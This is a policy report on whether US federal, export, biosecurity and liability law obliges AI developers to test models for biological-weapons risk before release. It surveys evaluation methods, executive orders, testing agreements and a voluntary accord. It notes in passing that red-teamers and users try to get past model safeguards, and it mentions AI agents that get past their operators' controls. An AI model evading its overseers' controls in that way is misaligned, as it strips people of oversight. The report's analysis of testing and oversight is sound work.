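# Is Any AI Developer Legally Required to Test a Model for Biological Risk Before Releasing It?

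## What would a legal duty to test for biological risk consist of?

A biological evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone make, obtain, enhance or release a harmful biological agent. The largest AI developers already run such tests before they release a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, says that in 2025 several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. The developers did this under policies they had written themselves. As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires them to test. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a duty, and some US states require developers to disclose how they test.

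A legal duty to test has several parts that a legislature can set separately: the danger to test for, the kind of test, how much freedom the developer has in choosing it, the models covered and when the test must happen. "Before release", or pre-deployment, means before a model becomes available outside its developer, whether as a service or as downloadable weights (the model's trained parameters). Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and a duty tied only to release does not cover that use.

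### Two routes to harm

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI model that raise different concerns. The first is the large language model, which learns from text and underlies chatbots. The concern is that it could help a novice carry out biology that experts already know, because it gathers scattered knowledge, tailors explanations to the user and provides information the user did not know to ask for. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological weapons work failed even though a virologist with a doctorate led it. Missing know-how may have been one of the obstacles, and a language model might have supplied some of it.

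How much a chatbot could help depends on tacit knowledge, the part of laboratory skill that nobody writes down. Sandbrink expects chatbots to help little with muscle memory, such as handling a pipette, and more with undocumented adjustments to a procedure that an expert could put into words. Experts still disagree. Some cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* hold that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious barriers for novices. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reviewed the studies and concluded that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones.

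A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and usually produces sequences rather than sentences. The fear is that experts might use such a model to design an agent worse than anything found in nature, which Sandbrink describes as raising the ceiling of harm. Researchers have used such models to generate working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which a laboratory confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI. They also point out that these models cannot take a user's intent into account or refuse a request. Counting refusals, a common check on chatbots, therefore makes little sense for them.

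AI agents combine the two routes. An agent is a language model that can use software tools and work through many steps by itself. It can choose a biological tool, prepare the input and interpret the output, which used to require a trained person. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that an agent and a biological tool together may have capabilities that are not apparent when either is evaluated alone. If a statute requires a developer to test its own model in isolation, the tests could miss those capabilities.

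Almost all of this biology is dual-use, meaning that the same skills serve vaccine research and weapons work, so a model is not dangerous merely because it knows a lot of virology. A more informative measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as internet search. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, lists three concerns in a RAND (2026) podcast: uplift, help in getting round controls on dangerous materials, and the design of novel agents.

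### How developers test

The simplest biological evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose scores can be compared across models or against human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, contains questions about how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong, and Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored about twice as high as virologists answering in their own fields. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on each new model. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that because benchmarks involve no human users, they cannot support any causal claim about what people achieve with a model's help.

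In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers, trying over many exchanges to get harmful help from the model and changing their approach as they go. According to a taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum, these exercises also test the model's safeguards. Any statute therefore has to specify which version of the model the developer must test. Testing with refusals and filters switched off measures what the model can do, while testing with them on measures what a customer could get out of it. The Forum says many capability tests take place before the developer adds safeguards. That unprotected version matters most for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can remove the safeguards.

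In an agent task, a model produces a finished piece of work rather than an answer. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had models write a program that would make a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. Each model had a programming environment, web search and the manufacturer's simulator, so it could check its own work. A grading program then checked whether the code ran and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation were right. Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience had up to five hours for the same task, and every model tested beat the median expert. Liu and colleagues also ran code from one model on a real robot three times, and the DNA was assembled correctly each time.

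Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. Both had internet access, one with AI models blocked and the other with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that stood in for stages of work with viruses, and assessors judged the results without knowing who was in which group. The AI group was no more likely to finish the core tasks but tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

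Researchers can run the same comparison more cheaply on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this and found large gains for novices, often up to expert level. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed. But they show how much a test's result depends on the method, and a statute that only requires a developer to "test" lets the developer choose the method.

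The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who measured how much a model helps with actual weapons work might violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they test it on harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A legal duty to test would have to accept this indirect evidence.

### Which documents bind a developer

Many documents call for biological evaluation, but most of them are not law. In the United States, Congress enacts statutes and authorises agencies to write regulations under them. The FDA, the federal regulator of food, drugs and cosmetics, says that its legal authority over a product can change only if Congress changes the law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind a company only through powers that a statute already grants, and a later president can revoke it.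 The 2023 executive order on AI called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons, but such a call is weaker than a statute.

A voluntary agreement binds only those who enter it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A code of practice is closer to law because it sets out one way to comply with a statute. A company that declines to sign the code must still comply with the statute in another way.

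Most testing so far has been done under company policy. Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a test shows one. These frameworks include commitments to biological evaluation, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can normally rewrite its own framework. A legislature can change that by ordering developers to publish a framework and keep to it. Some risk-management practices are becoming legal requirements in a small number of regimes, according to the policy institute IISD's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

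### Five levels of duty

We can sort binding laws by how much they require into five levels, each with a counterpart in a more familiar trade.

1. Publish a policy on testing. A listed company's annual report works like this: the company must disclose its risks, and investors judge them. A developer whose policy promises very little testing could still comply.
2. Test by one's own method. US cosmetics makers are legally responsible for the safety of their products, but the FDA states that neither the law nor its regulations require specific tests to demonstrate it.
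3. Test to a set standard. US federal rules lay down crash tests for cars, and the manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them.
4. Be tested by an outsider. An independent auditor examines a listed company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. The auditor does not license the company to trade.
5. Obtain approval before release. For a new drug, FDA experts review safety, quality and effectiveness before anyone may sell it. There are exceptions even here, since FDA's *Is It a Cosmetic, a Drug, or Both?* explains that some over-the-counter medicines need only conform to a published set of conditions.

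Only the fifth level stops a release by itself. At levels two to four, a developer could test a model, get an alarming result and still lawfully release the model, unless the statute also says what must follow from the result. The third level is also hard to put into practice because someone has to write the standard, and Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers have yet to agree on which capabilities create the greatest risk. In 2023, Sandbrink argued for an external, independent audit before release, which is close to the fourth level.

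### Training compute as a legal measure

A statute must also say which models it covers, and legislators have mostly done this by size, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. Each operation, such as a multiplication, is one FLOP (floating-point operation). The total equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds of training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

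The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

The case for using training compute as the measure is mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins and knows it before release, whereas a capability test requires a finished model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing.

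*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models, because better training methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler accept the trend but expect it to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. Their answer works better for chatbots than for biological AI models, because a small model trained on dangerous data may pose more risk than its FLOP count suggests.

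People disagree about which operations should count toward a model's training compute. Refinements after the main training run use few operations but can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes these refinements in the total. Heim and Koessler would leave them out, partly because other companies often repeat them on the same model.

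### Three example releases

Three invented models make the differences between laws easier to see.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | General-purpose | Biological, DNA | General-purpose |
| Training compute | 3×10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5×10^25 FLOP |
| Developer | Company, $2 billion revenue | Non-profit institute | Company, $100 million revenue |
| Open weights | No | Yes | Yes |

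Model A exceeds both thresholds, and its developer is large by any measure, including revenue, which some laws test in addition to FLOPs. Model C is at five times the European threshold and half the American one. Model B is at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one, but it is the only one of the three built to work directly with genetic sequences.

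## Does United States federal law require it, and did it ever?

No federal instrument written for AI has required a developer to test a model for biological risk. An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 came fairly close, because under it the Commerce Department could make the largest developers hand over the results of any biological tests they had chosen to run. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Current federal arrangements are voluntary, and the most recent order on testing is about hacking.

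### The 2023 order and its legal footing

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out principles for federal agencies to follow. One was that AI must be safe, which the order said calls for ways to test systems "before they are put to use". This principle did not require developers to test their models. Section 4.2 did apply to developers. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Its first example was helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

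Biden needed a statute to bind companies, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The president's powers under the Act include obtaining information, requiring reports and inspecting records. The Commerce Department was already using these powers to survey industries that matter to the military.

Critics doubted that the Act covered AI safety. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, called the order a significant overreach. It argued that the Act defines national defence narrowly and that earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. Commerce made its own case in a proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024). It said that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and security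 software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and how reliable they were. It added that the government needed to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

Commerce has a fairly strong case for collecting basic facts about who is training which models, because the Act gives it broad power to gather information. The link to industry is weaker for biological test results. Commerce argued that the results would help it judge whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the dangers the tests revealed.

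### Reporting tests and running them

Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held their models' weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, to write guidance on these tests. Until NIST did so, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers. The first danger listed was that a model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

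Under that wording, a company that had run no biological tests during the interim period had no results to report and broke no rule. It is less clear whether companies would have had to test after NIST's guidance. They would then have reported how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on the guidance, and this arguably assumed that the tests would take place.

Other parts of the order count against that reading. NIST's guidelines were meant "to enable" developers to run red-team tests, not to require them. Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to send the president recommendations on regulating models that might pose CBRN risks, including "requirements for safety evaluations". There would have been little point in asking for that advice if the order already imposed such requirements. The statute also counts against that reading, because the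 power Commerce relied on is a power to obtain information.

The order required a developer to tell the government in confidence what it knew, but not to publish a policy, run a test or wait for permission. It therefore does not fit any of the five levels of duty. Nothing in section 4.2 stopped a developer from releasing a model, even if its test results were alarming.

The order went further in one respect than a duty tied to release would have, because companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", starting with training they had only planned. It would have covered a model throughout months of internal use before the company sold it.

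### A lower threshold for biological models

Until Commerce defined more detailed criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips at full speed would pass 10^23 operations in under four days, so a well-funded research institute could reach it without the budget of a large AI company.

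This lower threshold covered small biological models that a single compute limit would miss, but it was hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Under that definition, a model had to be trained on "broad data", have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful across a wide range of contexts. A model that works only with DNA might meet none of those conditions. The order nevertheless directed Commerce to apply the reporting requirement to "any model" above the thresholds, and it did not specify which provision should prevail.

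The red-team provision also fit these models poorly. The biological item on its list covered tests of whether a model lowered the barrier for people trying to get biological weapons. A developer that instead tested whether its model could help experts design a worse pathogen could have argued that the item didn't cover its results.

Other sections assigned work on biological risk to government agencies and placed no duty on developers. The Department of Energy had to develop tools to evaluate whether models could produce outputs that represented biological threats. The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity, including generative models trained on biological data, from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. A later testing rule could have drawn on this work.

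### Commerce's survey and proposed rule

The reporting requirement took effect, at least in part. On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024) reports that by September the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power.

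That month the Bureau proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular. A company would notify the Bureau every quarter if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would have to cover the results of red-team tests, and the Bureau explained in its proposal that these included any tests relating to biological weapons. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

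The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that complying would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It also observed that all or virtually all models then in use had required fewer than 10^26 operations. The companies' answers would have been confidential, so outside scientists could not have checked whether a company's biological tests were any good.

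The proposed rule also left out the order's biological threshold, the part that best fitted biological AI models. The Bureau said that models trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data, would "be addressed in a separate survey".

Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, and the Bureau did not finish the rule before the change of government in January 2025. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as not finalised in November 2024. A February 2026 copy of the FR Tracker page on the same proposal (2024) still showed no final rule. The quarterly reports never became a legal duty because a proposed rule is not binding.

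### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This removed the president's instruction to Commerce to collect reports from AI developers, but it did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under the old order. Two senior White House officials had to review those actions and decide which to rescind, replace or amend.

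Trump therefore ended a way for the government to demand the results of voluntary tests. He did not abolish a federal duty to test models for biological risk, because no such duty existed.

The statute behind that channel, the Defense Production Act, was unaffected. Commerce's proposal also rested on an older order, Executive Order 13603, which delegated the president's powers under the Act to the department. That order is not among the 78 actions that Trump revoked. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a president could tell Commerce to start collecting biological test results again without new legislation. Ordering companies to run the tests would be legally riskier, because Commerce relied on a power to collect information, and a company that has not run a test has no result to hand over.

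### Testing by agreement

CAISI, part of NIST, is the main federal body that now tests AI models. It recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still more familiar. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

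CAISI's role comes from a designation made under the direction of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include developing guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements. None of these tasks involves compelling a company to submit a model, so CAISI relies on developers' permission to test unreleased models.

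The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when Biden was president. They survived the revocation, as one would expect of agreements that depended on the companies' consent. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before deployment and for research on AI capabilities and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

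Some of the agreements' terms suit biological evaluation well. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing after release, when a developer may have updated the model or users may have found new ways to bypass its safeguards.

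CAISI has reported more than 40 evaluations, which shows that companies do cooperate, but not how many of the evaluations included biology, what methods the testers used or whether any company changed its plans because of a result. Very little about the biological testing is public. Some of that secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of what a model can do with a dangerous pathogen could help an attacker, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the tests would satisfy a biosecurity expert.

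The clearest public example of CAISI's work on weapons-related science concerns chemistry. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, written so that either a harmless or a dangerous researcher might plausibly ask them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use.

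DualChem keeps its questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, and a biological benchmark would need the same protection. A chemistry test does not substitute for a biological one because it does not measure, for instance, whether a model can help someone grow a virus or fix a failed experiment with living cells.

In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which retells the same story, adds that the centre has published none of its regular safety assessments since August. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.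 Critics quoted in the story fear that officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry. The story gives no example of this, but no statute fixes what the centre must test or publish, so its voluntary testing programme has few protections against it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with testing before release. It was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending government computer systems and critical infrastructure. Section 3 covers new AI models and gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

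The agencies first had to create a classified benchmarking process to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order sets no figure for training compute, so a model qualifies by what it can do. Because the process is classified, a developer may not be able to tell on its own whether its model qualifies.

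The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model early to "other trusted partners", and it can work with the government to choose those partners. The order does not guarantee the government a month with every model before the public gets it.

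This review is voluntary, although some reports have called it mandatory. A company that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order. The word "shall" in section 3 applies to the agencies, which had to build a framework that developers "would be able to" use. Another clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

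That clause rules out using section 3 to create the fifth level of duty, approval before release. It does not expressly exclude the second, third or fourth level, because it does not mention testing duties that involve no licence, but nothing in the order creates those levels. The clause also could not stop Congress from passing a testing law, since an executive order cannot limit what Congress enacts.

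The order never mentions biology in its trigger, its purposes, its instructions to agencies or anywhere else. Its opening section mentions "new national security considerations" and, in general terms, threats to the country, which would ordinarily be understood to include biological weapons. But the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that gave excellent help with making a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service's explanation for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both present the order as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity.

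The choice of agencies fits this focus. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on section 3, while NIST's director has a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI or any agency responsible for public health.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it had not released the document, the measures testers would use or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), the tests are for hacking, and the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

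The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot rule out that the agencies and developers also agreed to test for biological risk. But the order did not tell the agencies to do so, and any such testing would be as voluntary as the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, argues that the country should not rely on trust in institutions to accept high-stakes AI outputs when it could ask for evidence that others can verify. A secret framework makes such verification difficult even for cyber risks.

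In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. These practices are also voluntary and do not require biological tests. They deal with AI agents that act without instructions and get past their operators' controls.

Another recent order, Executive Order 14365, concerns state AI laws.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

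NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its external auditor therefore does not meet the fourth level of duty, under which an outsider must test the model. An auditor could also review a company's controls without testing its models. It might confirm that the company had followed its own biological testing policy without asking whether the tests were hard enough.

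Trump later appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Head Topics, the administration has not specified how it will monitor the companies' voluntary commitments. The accord may still affect their behavior, since a company that breaks a public promise made at the White House risks embarrassment and perhaps pressure for stricter laws. Developers that did not sign the accord have made no such commitments.

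### How the federal instruments would treat the three models

Suppose American developers had built Models A, B and C. The table shows what they would have been asked to do under each instrument while it was in effect or, for the Commerce proposal, if it had taken effect.

| Instrument | Model A (general, 3×10^26 FLOP) | Model B (DNA, 10^24 FLOP) | Model C (general, open weights, 5×10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
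| Executive Order 14110 | Report to Commerce, including the results of any biological red-team tests | The same, under the lower biological threshold | No report |
| Commerce's proposed rule | Notify Commerce quarterly and answer its questions | Nothing, pending a separate survey | Nothing |
| CAISI agreements | Testing if the developer agrees | Testing if the developer agrees | Testing if the developer agrees |
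| Executive Order 14409 | Optional early access if the NSA finds advanced cyber capabilities | Nothing in practice | Optional early access if the NSA finds advanced cyber capabilities |
| White House Accord | Unenforceable commitments if the developer signed | None, unless the developer signed | None, unless the developer signed |

Model B shows how much the federal position has changed. Its training compute was ten times the biological threshold in Executive Order 14110, so Commerce could have demanded the results of any relevant tests. It is unclear whether the order covered the model's developer, a non-profit institute, because it applied to "companies" and did not define the word. The proposed rule would have settled this by defining companies to include research centres and academic institutions, but it deferred biological models to another survey. Under Executive Order 14409, a model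 that produces DNA sequences could not realistically meet a test of hacking ability.

Model C fell below the general threshold in 2023, so its developer did not have to report it. The 2026 order sets no minimum size, so Model C could qualify if it were good enough at hacking. Its developer could then choose whether to offer the government early access, and either way could lawfully publish the weights without running any biological tests. Model A's developer has the same freedom under federal AI policy, despite the model's size and the company's $2 billion in revenue.

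## Do existing biosecurity, export and liability laws fill the gap?

A lawyer might try to apply several older US laws on dangerous biology, sensitive exports and harmful products to an AI model, but none of them requires a biological evaluation. They cover possessing pathogens, intending to make a weapon, federally funded experiments, transfers abroad and injuries that have already happened. Releasing a model does not by itself trigger any of them.

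### Listed pathogens and biological weapons

The strictest of these rules concern materials. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, two federal agencies keep a list of biological agents and toxins that could seriously threaten the public, animals or plants, and review it every two years. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent must follow the programme's regulations. Laboratories holding one must write safety and security plans for officials to certify. Agents that are not on the list are subject to almost no federal oversight.

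A model is not an agent or a toxin, so its developer can release it without contacting the programme. Even if Model B, the DNA model, produced the sequence of a listed virus, its developer would possess only a file. The rules would apply to a user who built the virus. By contrast, US law classifies certain information about atomic weapons from the moment it is created. The Belfer Center notes that no such rule covers biological AI models or their outputs.

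The federal ban on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175, depends on intent. It prohibits knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing any biological agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation do so. Section 175 has no list of agents, so it covers new pathogens. The Belfer Center states that developing a novel pathogen that is not on the select agent list is not a federal crime, which is true of the select agent rules but not of section 175 if the pathogen is developed as a weapon.

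A developer that releases a general-purpose model for ordinary customers does not have that intention. Prosecutors would find it hard to show that the developer knowingly helped an attacker it had never heard of, even if its own tests had shown that the model could be misused. The ban therefore gives developers little reason to test. It may even discourage testing, because a developer that has run no tests knows less about what its model could do for an attacker.

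### Pathogen research and work done on a computer

Federal policy on pathogen research regulates experiments, mostly by attaching conditions to government funding. Policies from 2012 and 2014 covered select-agent research that someone could misuse, and a 2017 framework added a review of federally funded work expected to create or use pathogens with greater pandemic potential. In May 2024 the White House combined these into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

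A day before that date, on 5 May 2025, Executive Order 14292 gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also ends federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and lets agencies end funding for other biological research that could threaten public health or national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025).

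The order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent more transmissible or more harmful and could have serious consequences for society. Training or releasing a model does not change any infectious agent, so the definition does not naturally cover it. It is less clear how the definition applies to a scientist who uses a model to design a more transmissible virus but never builds it. OSTP could settle this in the revised policy. As of August 2026, according to the Belfer Center, it had published neither that policy nor the order's planned strategy for research without federal funding.

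In National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024 and Trump left in place, Biden told NIST to test whether AI models could help people develop biological and chemical weapons. He also told NIST to write voluntary standards for publishing computational models in biology and chemistry, but neither instruction binds developers.

The Belfer Center recommends making federal contracts, grants and computing credits conditional on basic biological safety requirements for AI, which it says would need no new statute. Such a condition could make the institute that developed Model B run a biological evaluation if it depended on federal grants, but not if it relied on private donors.

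### Export controls

Export law regulates transfers to other countries. In January 2025, the Commerce Department under Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and of the weights of advanced closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the controls on weights never took effect.

If the rule had survived, the developer of Model A might have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in certain countries. But the rule controlled who received the weights and where, and did not require the developer to find out what the model could do in biology. It would not have affected a release to American customers, and it did not cover open-weight models such as B and C.

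Commerce still controls exports of some DNA synthesisers, the machines that make DNA from a digital sequence, and of some software designed for them. The controls cover machines that can produce, in a single run, a continuous sequence of more than 1,500 bases (the "letters" of DNA) with an error rate below 5%. The Belfer Center says most benchtop synthesisers on the market fall outside these limits. Models A and C are not software for running a synthesiser, and Model B probably isn't either, since it proposes sequences but does not operate the machine.

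### Liability after harm

Negligence and product liability law give developers more reason to test, although neither applies until someone has been hurt. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and caused the harm by doing so. Under strict product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A court might first have to decide whether an AI model counts as a product.

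Testing could matter a good deal in a negligence case. A victim's lawyer could point to the evaluations that the largest developers run and argue that a reasonable developer would have done the same. It would be harder to prove that the missing test caused the harm, because the attacker's own serious crime would have come between the model's release and the injury, and the attacker might also have used other models and textbooks.

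The scale of the harm also weakens the incentive. A pandemic could cost far more than any developer could pay, and the first few claims might bankrupt the institute behind Model B. The Belfer Center makes a related comparison with cybersecurity, where companies pay for protection partly because attacks harm them directly. The losses from a biological attack fall mostly on the public and on governments.

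The Belfer Center concludes that current liability law is probably insufficient and would use liability as a backstop to safety requirements that apply in advance. It discusses treating certain AI systems as the law has long treated wild animals, whose keepers must pay for injuries the animals cause even if the keepers took reasonable care. This would make releasing a dangerous model more expensive, but the developer could still decide whether to test. The legislative framework that the White House proposed in March 2026 would protect AI companies from some third-party liability.

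### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A harmful design on a computer has to be made into physical material before it can infect anyone. Laboratories commonly buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which have a chance to stop dangerous orders. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews any order that matches. The company may also check the customer's identity and reasons for wanting the material.

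No federal law requires all American suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the government's guidance back to 2010, when it was a voluntary "best practice". The industry's own protocol is also voluntary. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which grew out of Biden's executive order on AI, was stronger. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Those suppliers would screen every order, verify customers who wanted sequences of concern and report suspicious requests. Privately funded laboratories could still buy from other suppliers.

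Executive Order 14292 gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace this framework too, a deadline that passed in August 2025. In early September 2026, *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's emergency preparedness office, still said that agencies "will revise or replace" it. Under the old framework, a group of agencies was also due to reassess the definition of a sequence of concern before 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That date has also passed, and suppliers still lack a settled federal standard.

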